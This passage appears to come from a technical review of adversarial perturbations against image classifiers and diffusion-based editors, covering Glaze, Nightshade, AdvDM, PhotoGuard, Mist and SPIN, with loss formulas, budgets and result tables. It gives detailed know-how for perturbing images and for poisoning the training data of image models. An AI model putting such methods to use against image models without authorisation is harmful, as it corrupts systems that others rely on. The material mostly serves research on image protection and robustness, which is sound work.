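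This proves that an adversarial example need not leave the manifold, but the spheres differ from images. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it, whereas natural images seem to have far fewer dimensions than pixels. The effect weakens as the dimension falls. In 40 dimensions, the same formula gives 0.37, and the attack found no errors in the tests with fewer than 100 dimensions.

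In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested on-manifold and off-manifold attacks on real images. They computed the principal components of each class's training images, which are the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most to least variation. They counted the top components as on-manifold and the bottom ones as off-manifold. An attack confined to the top 500 components reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92 to 12 per cent, and one confined to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22 per cent.

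This result need not contradict Shamir and colleagues, because the two experiments answer different questions. Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of directions, whereas off-manifold attacks usually have the advantage of more. With the numbers equal, the classifier was more sensitive to the kinds of variation that are common in its training images. "On-manifold" is a loose label for those directions, though, because the principal components span a flat space of 500 dimensions, and a point in that space need not look like a photograph.

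Their second method, which changes the latent code of a generative model, reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.4 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent under ordinary PGD. PGD was stronger on MNIST, and both attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero on ImageNet. These comparisons are rough because the generative attack has no limit on how much it can change the pixels. The results of adversarial training are more informative. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary adversarial examples raised its accuracy to 50 per cent under PGD, but only to 8.5 per cent under the generative attack. On-manifold and off-manifold attacks therefore seem to exploit partly separate weaknesses, as Stutz and colleagues had argued.

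### The network's own manifold

These experiments all measure where perturbed images lie relative to natural images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample from this manifold, they start with random noise and follow the gradient of the network's confidence until the confidence passes the threshold.

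They measure the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and equals the number of pixel values if the variance is the same in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, it was about 10. A nearest-neighbour estimate gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. For CLIP, with a text prompt in place of a class, the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and a prompt of meaningless letters gave about the same value as "a photo of a bedroom".

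A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point. In a toy model that treats a network's perceptual manifold (the images it confidently assigns to a class) as an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Every picture of a dog would then be close to an image that the network confidently labels a cat. If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. This is a correlation, and robust training might both lower the dimension and make networks harder to fool. The study's samples also start as noise that varies in every dimension, so a high participation ratio shows that the set extends widely but not how much of the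 space it fills.

On this account, a perturbed image is off the natural-image manifold but still well inside a region where the network makes confident predictions. Similarly, the encoder $z = u + 10v$ in the earlier example gave an unnatural image an ordinary code. Salvatore and colleagues studied classifiers and CLIP, so their results do not show whether the encoder of a latent diffusion model has the same property.

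### Inverting and regenerating an image

In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) used a diffusion model as a stand-in for the manifold, though the attacks they studied targeted classifiers. They used DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise and can therefore run backwards. They ran it backwards to turn each image into noise, then forwards to regenerate the image. They did this for 10,000 clean images and 10,000 successfully attacked ones, then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups of regenerated images apart.

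On CIFAR-10, the detector was right 97.4 per cent of the time for AutoAttack, a sequence of four strong attacks, and 95.4 per cent for PGD. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy for PGD rose from 93.2 per cent at a budget of 1/255 to 99.8 per cent at 8/255. ImageNet accuracy across all the attacks ranged from 88.9 per cent, for an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, to 99.95 per cent, for a single large gradient step.

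Lorenz and colleagues found that a detector trained on five kinds of attack with small perturbations also recognised larger perturbations from the same attacks. They describe its transfer to unforeseen attacks as "very low", although some individual pairs of attacks transferred well.

They take the high accuracies as compelling evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold that the diffusion model has learned. That conclusion is too strong, because they never measured distance from the manifold. A detector can succeed using any consistent difference between the two groups. If it were responding to distance from the manifold, it should also catch new attacks that push images off the manifold. Its poor transfer suggests that it learned features specific to particular attacks.

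Detection accuracy also rose with the number of regeneration steps. For PGD at 1/255, it was 53 per cent with 250 steps, 80 per cent with 500, 93 per cent with 1,000 and 96 per cent with 2,000. If the steps were infinitely small, running the sampler backwards and then forwards would return the input exactly, whether or not it was on the manifold. More steps should therefore preserve more of the perturbation, and the detector may be picking up what is left of it. High accuracy also does not require a diffusion model. In the paper's own comparison on ImageNet with AutoAttack at 4/255, a detector based on Fourier spectra scored 97.1 per cent and its diffusion-based detector scored 95.8 per cent.

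### The structure of Glaze and Nightshade perturbations

Glaze and Nightshade are tools that artists use to perturb their own images against diffusion models. Glaze shifts an artwork's features towards another style. Nightshade shifts an image's features towards another concept, for example from dog to cat, so that a model trained on many such images learns the wrong meaning for a word. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined both tools and concluded that their perturbations are structured and follow the content of the image, and are not random noise.

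Martin and colleagues made four versions of nine images: clean, Glaze, Nightshade, and Nightshade followed by Glaze. They passed all 36 through the encoder of LightShed, a network that detects such perturbations, and plotted the features on a two-dimensional map that keeps close neighbours together. The four versions of each image formed one cluster, with smaller groups inside it by tool. Martin and colleagues infer that the perturbations remain "tightly coupled to the original image manifold". But four nearly identical versions of an image would probably cluster together whether the perturbations were on or off the manifold, because different images are much further apart.

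Their spatial test is even less convincing. They black out a small window of the clean image, compute the average absolute difference between the result and the perturbed image, and repeat this with the window in every position. Inside the window, the difference is just the brightness of the perturbed image, which is usually far larger than the perturbation, so the resulting map mostly shows brightness. They acknowledge part of this problem, since all three treatments of a softly lit cube gave nearly identical maps that followed the lighting.

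The frequency analysis provides better evidence. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different widths and orientations, and an image with strong edges or shading has most of its energy in a few orientations. Martin and colleagues subtracted the clean image's spectrum from the perturbed image's and found that the changes lined up with those orientations. In a picture of a hand, for instance, Glaze's changes followed the same star shape as the clean spectrum.

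This result has two problems. The comparison uses logarithms of the spectra, and on that scale even plain noise would leave a pattern shaped by the image, because it changes weak frequencies proportionally more than strong ones. The two summaries for the shaded cube also disagree about Glaze, since the difference map shows less energy at the lowest frequencies while the averaged curve shows more.

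On balance, the perturbations seem to depend on image content, as expected when an optimiser computes a separate one for each image. This doesn't settle whether the perturbed images lie off the manifold, because a perturbation can follow the content closely and still be something no camera would record, such as a faint ripple alongside every edge.

The same experiments show why detection rates are a poor measure of distance from the manifold. LightShed flagged 77 per cent of test images with patches of Gaussian noise but none when the noise was enlarged fourfold into smoother blotches, though neither kind of noise belongs in a natural image. In a shorter follow-up, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma made noise that was fine in textured areas and coarse in smooth ones. LightShed detected it more often than it detected Glaze and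 less often than Nightshade, although the noise had not been optimised against a diffusion model. The researchers limit their conclusions to detectors that, like LightShed, work by reconstructing the perturbation.

### Measured distance and inferred distance

Of these studies, only the one by Stutz and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples lie from an image manifold, and it used small pictures of letters and clothing. For larger photographs, Shamir and colleagues measured angles and attack distances relative to a crude approximation of the manifold. For perturbations against diffusion models, researchers infer that the images are off the manifold because a detector can find them or because of their position in a network's features, as when perturbed portraits drift away from the word "person" in CLIP's feature space.

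The inference is probably correct, but it is uninformative because random noise also pushes images off the manifold. If photographs of 150,528 values lie near a manifold of 43 dimensions, the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues for ImageNet, a random perturbation has more than 99.9 per cent of its length off the manifold. Densely textured pictures would be an exception because they have many more local dimensions. Random noise is thus about as far off the manifold as an optimised perturbation of the same size, yet it usually does much less damage. Distance from the manifold cannot explain that difference, which must depend on which off-manifold directions the optimisation finds and how the particular model responds to them.

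## Attacks on a fixed model: image-editing experiments

The direction of a perturbation depends on the loss being optimised. Image owners have mostly used either the denoiser's error in predicting noise or the distance between the image's latent code and that of another image. In the experiments in this section, the editing model's weights stay fixed, and whoever computes the perturbation usually has access to them. Under these conditions, perturbations reliably make edits worse. But lowering the noise-prediction error spoils edits as well as raising it does, which counts against the idea that edits fail because the model assigns the image a low probability.

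### Raising the noise-prediction error

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced AdvDM to stop diffusion models from imitating paintings. Their starting point is close to the off-manifold explanation. They want the change $\delta$, within the budget, that makes the image as improbable as possible under the model:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; p_\theta(x+\delta)$$

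This probability is impractical to compute for a diffusion model, so they raise the training loss instead. For a latent diffusion model with encoder $E$, that loss is

$$L_{\text{noise}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\right\|^2, \qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

AdvDM estimates the expectation over all timesteps and noise arrays by sampling. Each PGD update has a step size of 1/255 and uses a new random timestep and fresh noise, so over 40 updates the perturbation has to work at many noise levels.

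The training loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-probability, so raising the loss does not guarantee that the negative log-probability rises. AdvDM finds images on which the denoiser predicts badly, but those images may not be improbable under the model.

For image-to-image editing, Liang and colleagues show only side-by-side pictures, in which Stable Diffusion's edits of perturbed photographs look unrealistic. Their measurements come from textual inversion, but give an idea of how much computation and perturbation the attack needs. Unperturbed images gave an FID of 54. Ten updates took 1.8 seconds per image and raised it to 123, 40 updates took 6.3 seconds and raised it to 186, and 1,000 updates took 167 seconds but raised it only to 212. Increasing the perturbation budget also had diminishing returns. FID hardly changed at 2/255, reached 117 at 4/255 and 186 at 8/255, and rose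 only to 240 at 32/255.

### Pulling the code towards another picture

PhotoGuard aims at a particular wrong result. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, call the idea immunisation, and their goal is to make edits of the image unrealistic. PhotoGuard has two versions. The encoder attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\left\|E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\right\|^2,$$

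where $z_{\text{target}}$ might be the code of a plain grey image. The editor then starts from a code that resembles the grey image's, although a person still sees the photograph. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, describe the result as an edit that fails to keep the original subject. The attack never runs the denoiser, so it is cheap.

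The full-diffusion attack works on the finished edit. *MIRAGE* (2026) writes its objective as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\left\|f(x+\delta)-y_{\text{target}}\right\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the whole editing process, from encoder through denoising steps to decoder, and $y_{\text{target}}$ might be an all-black image. The gradient has to pass backwards through the denoising steps, and the owner must fix a prompt and a sampling procedure before starting.

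Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, timed both attacks with 100 updates. On a GPU, the encoder attack took 8 seconds and 6.5 GB of memory per image, and the full-diffusion attack took 212 seconds and 30.8 GB. On a CPU, they took about 5 and 45 minutes respectively. The full attack's extra time and memory brought little improvement. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the LPIPS distance between edits of perturbed and clean images was 0.584 for the encoder attack and 0.552 for the full one. The full attack made edits slightly less similar to the source photograph, with a CLIP similarity of 0.662 against 0.677.

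Mist (Liang and Wu, 2023) maximizes a weighted sum of AdvDM's loss and the negative of PhotoGuard's distance to a target code. This is meant to disrupt denoising and move the image's code toward the target at the same time. Liang and Wu use a default weight of 10,000 between the terms and 100 updates. They found that the target term is very sensitive to the choice of target image, and they recommend choosing it carefully because a good target also makes the perturbation harder to remove.

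Most later methods vary these ideas. According to *DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), the usual objectives in the field involve the latent code, the predicted noise, or both. EditShield pushes the latent code away from the original without aiming for a particular target, and DiffusionGuard attacks the denoiser to prevent inpainting, in which the editor regenerates a masked part of the picture. Semantic Attack instead disrupts the layers where the denoiser combines the prompt with the picture.

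### A cheaper gradient

AdvDM and Mist need the derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input, a very large matrix called the Jacobian. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, leave it out. By the chain rule, the gradient of the noise-prediction loss is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\,(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right],$$

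where $\lambda(t)$ is a weight for each timestep. Their approximation deletes the middle derivative:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{noise}} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(t)\,(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right].$$

The shortcut comes from score distillation, a technique for generating three-dimensional objects with an image model. With it, the attack runs the denoiser only forwards and backpropagates only through the encoder. Memory fell from about 16 GB to 8 GB, and time per image from about 65 seconds to 30. Xue and colleagues justify skipping backpropagation through the denoiser by arguing that the attack mainly exploits the encoder. That claim needs separate tests of each component.

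The simplified gradient also has a simple geometric meaning. Let $z_0 = E(x)$ be the image's code and $\hat z_0$ the denoiser's estimate of it from the noisy version. Substituting the predicted noise into the mixing formula gives

$$z_0-\hat z_0=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon).$$

The error in the predicted noise therefore points from the denoiser's estimate of the code to the actual code. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, one number in the code is 0.6, and the noise added to it is 0.2. If the denoiser predicts noise of 0.3, its estimate of that number is 0.5, so the noise error and the gap between the actual number and the estimate are both 0.1. Raising the loss moves the number above 0.6, away from the estimate, and lowering the loss moves it down towards 0.5. The real update is less direct because it changes the code only through the pixels and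 uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

### Lowering the error also spoils edits

Xue and colleagues tested perturbations that raise the denoiser's noise-prediction error and perturbations that lower it. Lowering the error blurred the edits, although one would expect an image on which the denoiser predicts noise unusually well to be easy to edit. These perturbations also looked more natural than the ones that raise the error, with edges that followed those in the picture.

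The algebra above suggests a reason for the blur. The denoiser's estimate is an average over possible clean codes, and at substantial noise levels this averaging removes fine detail. A code pulled towards that average therefore loses detail before the edit begins. This argument covers only the simplified gradient, but lowering the loss with the full gradient also produced blur.

They compared the methods on 600 anime pictures, portraits, landscapes and artworks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 updates. They edited the images with a latent diffusion model at three levels of added noise. PhotoGuard here refers to the encoder attack, which used the same target image as Mist.

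| Perturbation | FID, weakest edit | FID, strongest edit | LPIPS, strongest edit | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 84 | 0.17 | – | – |
| AdvDM (error raised) | 252 | 297 | 0.63 | 65 s | 16 GB |
| Error raised, short gradient | 243 | 299 | 0.62 | 30 s | 8 GB |
| Error lowered, full gradient | 199 | 221 | 0.69 | 65 s | 16 GB |
| Error lowered, short gradient | 206 | 232 | 0.63 | 30 s | 8 GB |
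| PhotoGuard | 342 | 375 | 0.58 | 30 s | 8 GB |
| Mist | 347 | 372 | 0.58 | 65 s | 16 GB |

The shortcut barely reduced effectiveness. Mist did about as much damage as PhotoGuard but took twice the time and memory, so its noise-prediction term seems to have added little on this task.

Each loss damages edits in a recognisable way. AdvDM makes them distorted and garishly coloured. PhotoGuard and Mist leave the target pattern visible in them. Lowering the error blurs them. PhotoGuard and Mist have the highest FID, presumably because the same pattern appears in every edit and shifts the whole set, but they have the lowest LPIPS of any perturbation at the strongest setting. Human raters preferred the blur, giving the short-gradient version an average protection score of 4.34, compared with 3.23 for PhotoGuard and 2.03 for AdvDM.

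The experiment was a limited test of editing because its prompts, such as "a portrait photo", specified no particular change. It mostly measured whether the model could still redraw the picture. The perturbations were also probably visible, since images perturbed with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist had LPIPS distances of 0.44 to 0.46 from the originals.

Still, edits also fail when the perturbation lowers the loss, which moves the image to where the model predicts well. AdvDM's rationale, that edits fail when the model assigns an image low probability, does not explain this result. Images perturbed to raise or lower the loss may all lie off the natural-image manifold, as almost any perturbed image does, but unfamiliarity to the denoiser cannot be the general cause of the damage.

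### One perturbation for every image

All of these methods run a separate optimisation for each picture. Lee and colleagues trained a single perturbation that an owner can simply add to any image. They chose a target concept, such as "tiger", and worked with the output $C_\ell$ of each layer $\ell$ in which the denoiser combines the prompt with the picture. Training minimises the sum of two losses over many images:

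$$L_{\text{inject}}=\sum_\ell\left\|C_\ell(x+\delta,\,t_{\text{tiger}})-C_\ell(x_{\text{tiger}},\,t_{\text{tiger}})\right\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{suppress}}=-\sum_\ell\left\|C_\ell(x+\delta,\,t)-C_\ell(x,\,t)\right\|^2$$

Minimising the injection loss changes the image so that, when the prompt is for a tiger, the model's internal outputs match those for a real picture of a tiger. Minimising the suppression loss moves the outputs for the image's own caption away from their original values. The experiments used 10,000 captioned images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a perturbation budget of 10/255.

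They tested the universal perturbation on 500 generated pictures of ten kinds of subject, each with two edit prompts, and averaged over ten random seeds. Edits of the perturbed pictures differed from edits of the clean ones by an LPIPS of 0.606, slightly more than the 0.584 of the image-specific encoder attack, which had a larger budget of 16/255. The universal perturbation was also less visible, with an LPIPS distance from the original of 0.355 instead of 0.471. The scores were almost the same on a set of real photographs (0.609 and 0.605), which suggests that using pictures made by a diffusion model did not make the test unusually easy or hard.

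Two comparisons show how much the objective matters. When they trained the encoder attack as a universal perturbation with the same 10/255 budget, it reached only 0.452. A version of their own method, trained on artificial jigsaw patterns with no photographs except the target, reached 0.557.

A universal perturbation is evidence against explanations that depend on the shape of the manifold around each image. The directions along the manifold are different for an image of a bus and an image of a face, but the same perturbation disrupts edits of both. It does so because the model responds to it as if it were an image of a tiger. Edits of perturbed photographs even resembled edits of the perturbation alone.

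### Predicting the edit in one step

The full-diffusion attack optimises the result that the owner cares about, but it is slow. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, replace most of the edit with a prediction. They first run the complete edit on the clean picture and save its final code, $z_{\text{ref}}$. For the perturbed picture, they run only the beginning of the edit, make four slightly different continuations by adding random noise, and jump from each to a predicted final code $\tilde z_0^{(k)}$. The perturbation maximises the average distance from the clean result:

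$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} d_{\cos}\left(\tilde z_0^{(k)},\,z_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $d_{\cos}$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two codes. For a denoiser that predicts noise, the jump uses the same estimate $\hat z_0$ as before.

They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. A flow-matching model mixes the clean code $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ linearly, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$. Its network predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-z_0$, so the predicted clean code is $z_t-t\,v$.

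Gu and colleagues used 500 pictures, each with its original instruction and five others that the optimiser had not seen. They compared edits of the perturbed and clean versions of each picture, using the same sampling noise for both. On Stable Diffusion 3 with the original instruction, SPIN had an LPIPS of 0.673, AdvDM 0.539, PhotoGuard's full attack 0.395 and its encoder attack 0.325. Random perturbations already scored 0.280, only slightly below PhotoGuard's encoder attack. Much of what such an experiment counts as damage can therefore be ordinary sensitivity to any small change in the input.

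SPIN took 16 seconds per image, compared with 311 for the full-diffusion attack and 15 for AdvDM. SPIN used 20 updates, and the timing comparison implies that the other methods did too. If so, some may have stopped well short of their best result.

The one-step prediction accounts for most of the improvement. With one continuation instead of four, LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 3 was 0.653 for the original instruction and 0.570 for new instructions. Using four gave the same score for new instructions. The extra continuations helped more on InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, where they raised LPIPS for new instructions from 0.515 to 0.554.

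Two vision-language models also judged whether each edit had failed, either by not following the instruction or by looking badly degraded. On Stable Diffusion 3, edits of pictures perturbed with SPIN failed 90 per cent of the time with the original instruction and 85 per cent with new ones. No other method exceeded 69 per cent on new instructions. But these rates include the editor's own mistakes, and the main results give no rate for unperturbed pictures. Mist's rate rose from 56 to 66 per cent on new instructions even though its edits moved closer to those of unperturbed pictures, which suggests that the new instructions were harder to follow.

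### Older perturbations on newer editors

An owner who perturbs a picture cannot know which model someone will later use to edit it. Lee and colleagues made perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on other open models. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of perturbed and clean pictures, so higher values mean more disruption.

| Perturbation made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | InstructPix2Pix | SD 3 |
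|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.509 | 0.452 |
| PhotoGuard, full-diffusion attack | 0.552 | 0.611 | 0.533 | 0.465 |
| Semantic Attack | 0.490 | 0.626 | 0.433 | 0.384 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.467 |

The perturbations carried over well to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and less well to InstructPix2Pix. All of them were weakest on Stable Diffusion 3, where the universal perturbation lowered the similarity between edit and source only from 0.768, for clean pictures, to 0.720. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer as its denoiser instead of the convolutional network in the older versions, but it also has a different encoder, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made the difference.

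Inpainting results on FLUX, another transformer model, were mixed. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, LPIPS fell from 0.448 to 0.317 for DiffusionGuard and from 0.556 to 0.447 for AdvPaint, a related method. It stayed at 0.49 for the universal perturbation and rose from 0.357 to 0.413 for DiffVax, which trains a network to produce perturbations in one pass. But per-pixel differences shrank for all four, so the perturbations probably lost some strength.

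Transformers and flow matching do not seem to resist attack by themselves. When optimised on the editor being attacked, SPIN disrupted Stable Diffusion 3 almost as much as it disrupted InstructPix2Pix, and AdvDM disrupted Stable Diffusion 3 more (0.539 and 0.439). The attacks work less well on editors they were not optimised on. This is evidence against a purely geometric account, in which distance from the natural-image manifold causes the damage. The manifold is the same for every editor, so on that account a perturbed picture should be about equally hard for any editor that has learned the manifold well.

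### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

Most of these experiments count an edit as damaged if it differs from the edit of the clean picture. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, instead asked whether the edited image matches the prompt. They edited about 8,000 captioned photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without PhotoGuard perturbations. Each photograph had one prompt close to its caption and one far from it. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the far one described two cats on a couch.

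Two CLIP-based measures scored how well each edit matched its prompt. For close prompts, the edit of the perturbed photograph matched at least as well as the edit of the clean one in 54 and 62 per cent of cases on the two measures. For far prompts, the figures were 62 and 68 per cent. When the prompt asked for a new art style, the figures for PhotoGuard were 78 and 68 per cent. Mist and Glaze, tested on paintings, both had figures of 54 and 57 per cent.

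A share of 54 per cent is only slightly more than expected if the perturbation made no difference to the match. So the sounder conclusion for Mist and Glaze is that the perturbations did not stop the editor from following the prompt. The evidence that perturbations help the editor follow the prompt is stronger for PhotoGuard, especially for style changes.

Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. An editor keeps the clean parts of a picture and uses the prompt to fill in the noisy parts. They argue that a perturbation makes the latent code noisier at every step, so the editor fills in more from the prompt, and they illustrate this by decoding the intermediate codes of a photograph. They found the same trend when they replaced the perturbations with random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which suggests that the effect does not require optimised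 perturbations. The decoded codes are weak evidence for the rest of the mechanism, because a code could also look noisier if the encoder attack had moved it towards another picture.

Whether this is a failure of protection depends on what the image's owner wants. If an editing model turns a photograph of a girl into two cats on a couch, the result matches the prompt but no longer shows the girl. That might satisfy someone who wants to keep their face out of fake pictures, but it might not satisfy an artist who objects to any imitation of a painting's composition. CLIP scores against the prompt don't measure whether the edit still shows the same person.

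Tang and Bharati (2026) made that missing measurement in *PREEMPT*. They perturbed faces, artworks and objects with a budget of 12/255, edited them with InstructPix2Pix, and compared each edit with its source using networks that recognise faces, styles or objects. The average similarity was 0.73 for unperturbed pictures, 0.45 to 0.47 for PhotoGuard, Mist and SDST (a score-distillation method that also uses a target image), and 0.27 for AdvDM. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a perturbation can remove much of the source from an edit while leaving the editor able to follow the prompt.

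They also applied four edits in a row. Even unperturbed pictures drifted from their sources, with similarity falling to 0.49 when all the edits were of one kind, but perturbed pictures remained further away throughout. Their claim that protection decays over repeated edits is harder to accept. For each perturbation, they divide the similarity after editing by the similarity before and treat a fall in this ratio as lost protection, but the owner wants a lower similarity to the source. The same problem affects their finding that the ranking of methods changes between the first edit and the fourth.

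### What tests on a known editor leave open

A white-box test, in which the optimiser has the editor's weights, shows that a damaging perturbation exists for that editor, but these conditions are close to the best case for the picture's owner. *MIRAGE* points out that most of the powerful editors are available only through an interface that hides the weights, and a picture may also be resized before anyone edits it.

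An image's owner may know which editor will be used but not what instruction it will be given. Gu and colleagues tested protective perturbations with instructions that had not been used to optimise them. The LPIPS for PhotoGuard's full-diffusion attack fell from 0.395 with the original instructions to 0.299 with new ones, barely above the 0.280 that random perturbations reached with the original instructions. Optimising through the whole edit had mostly produced a perturbation that worked against one instruction. For AdvDM, whose loss does not depend on a finished edit, LPIPS fell only from 0.539 to 0.522.

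A spoiled edit is not enough to identify which part of the editor failed. In most of these attacks, the gradient passes through both the denoiser and the encoder, and the optimiser changes the image in whatever way raises the loss fastest. An attack designed to mislead the denoiser may therefore succeed entirely by changing the latent code that the encoder passes to it.

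## Tests that separate the encoder from the denoiser

In most attacks on latent diffusion models, the encoder seems to be the main weak point. It turns a barely visible pixel change into a large change in the latent code, and the denoiser then edits the wrong code. The best evidence is that attacks usually fail when experiments take the encoder out of their path. A 2023 study named the denoiser as the weakest part, but all of its perturbations passed through the encoder first. Still, there are signs that the denoiser has a weakness of its own.

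### How far the code moves

Xue and colleagues compared the change in the code with the change in the pixels for pictures perturbed with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist. For each picture, they divided the largest change to any number in the code by the largest change to any pixel value, after normalising the two scales. The ratio reached about 10. This is unsurprising for PhotoGuard and Mist, whose losses favour perturbations that move the code. AdvDM's loss depends only on the denoiser's error, yet its perturbations also moved the code a long way.

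The ratio probably overstates the typical change. PGD pushes many pixel values to the edge of the budget, so the largest pixel change is also a common one, whereas the largest change in the code is the extreme among 16,384 numbers.

*VOID* seems to report the opposite. It gives Lipschitz constants for the encoder's two outputs, the mean and the variance. A Lipschitz constant is the most an output can change per unit of change in the image. Across five encoders, it was 0.63 to 0.88 for the mean, so the mean changes less than the image does, and 3.9 to 12.8 for the variance.

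Both results can be true if these constants measure straight-line distance. The code in early Stable Diffusion has 1/48 as many numbers as the image, so a change of the same length is about 7 ($\sqrt{48}$) times as large per number. The constant for that encoder's mean is 0.67, which still allows a typical number in the code to change nearly five times as much as a typical pixel value.

The similarity scores in *VOID* also imply that the perturbations move the codes a long way. With a budget of 8/255, codes perturbed by existing methods had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 with the original codes. At that similarity, a perturbed code differs from the original by at least 76 per cent of the original's length, whereas the pixel change is only around a tenth of the length of a typical image.

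*Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025), a paper on hiding messages in generated images, reports that the encoder damps random pixel noise. Its measure divides out the initial sensitivity, so it shows only that the error in the code grows slowly as the noise increases, and the error could still be large to begin with. An encoder that damps random noise could also respond strongly to optimised changes.

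*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) offers a reason for this sensitivity. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds random noise to the code during training. The noise forces similar images to have similar codes. With almost no noise, small changes to the image can produce large changes in the code. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that a typical KL weight leaves almost no noise, so this argument fits latent diffusion well.

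Some attacks use the encoder's outputs directly. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) disrupts edits by targeting the encoder's distribution for the code. *VOID* raises the variance of this distribution, which makes the sampled code noisier, but it also attacks the denoiser's response to the prompt.

### Decoding without denoising

Xue and colleagues then encoded each perturbed picture, decoded it immediately without running the denoiser, and compared the result with a full edit of the same picture. The two had similar faults, and each attack's characteristic damage, such as the target pattern or the blur, was already visible in the decoded picture. The denoiser therefore could not have caused the faults in the decoded pictures.

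This comparison shows that the damage starts in the encoder, but it cannot rule out that the denoiser makes it worse. It also rests on example pictures, with no score for how closely the faults match. The success of the gradient that skips the denoiser's derivative, and so takes less compute, also supports this conclusion about the encoder.

The decoded pictures also give mixed support to the prediction that the worst perturbations move a code along the latent manifold to the code of another natural image. PhotoGuard's results fit reasonably well, since the target pattern appears in the decoded picture. AdvDM's fit less well, because its decoded pictures look broken rather than like other photographs. Their codes probably left the latent manifold, and the denoiser failed to bring them all the way back.

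### Attacking the code directly

If the denoiser were fragile, an optimiser should be able to fool it by changing the latent code directly. Xue and colleagues tested this by running PGD on the code instead of the pixels, with AdvDM's noise-prediction loss. They let each number in the code change by up to 0.5 on a normalised scale, nearly ten times the usual pixel budget, so the attack could move the code about as far as the encoder had in the pixel attacks. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. In further tests with budgets labelled 16, 32 and 256, edits still resembled the picture decoded from the altered code, even at 256.

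If an edit resembles the decoded code, the denoiser worked correctly on the code it received. It will still produce a bad edit when the encoder gives it a bad code, as with the toy encoder that mapped an unnatural image to an ordinary code.

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* describes a similar test with fine-tuning. The researchers attacked the codes of a few portraits and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the altered codes. The altered codes decoded to portraits with an odd change of style, and the trained model generated pictures in much the same style with little further damage. This evidence is weaker because each number in the code could change by only 16/255. A pixel attack with that budget can move the code much further, so the smaller movement may explain part of the difference.

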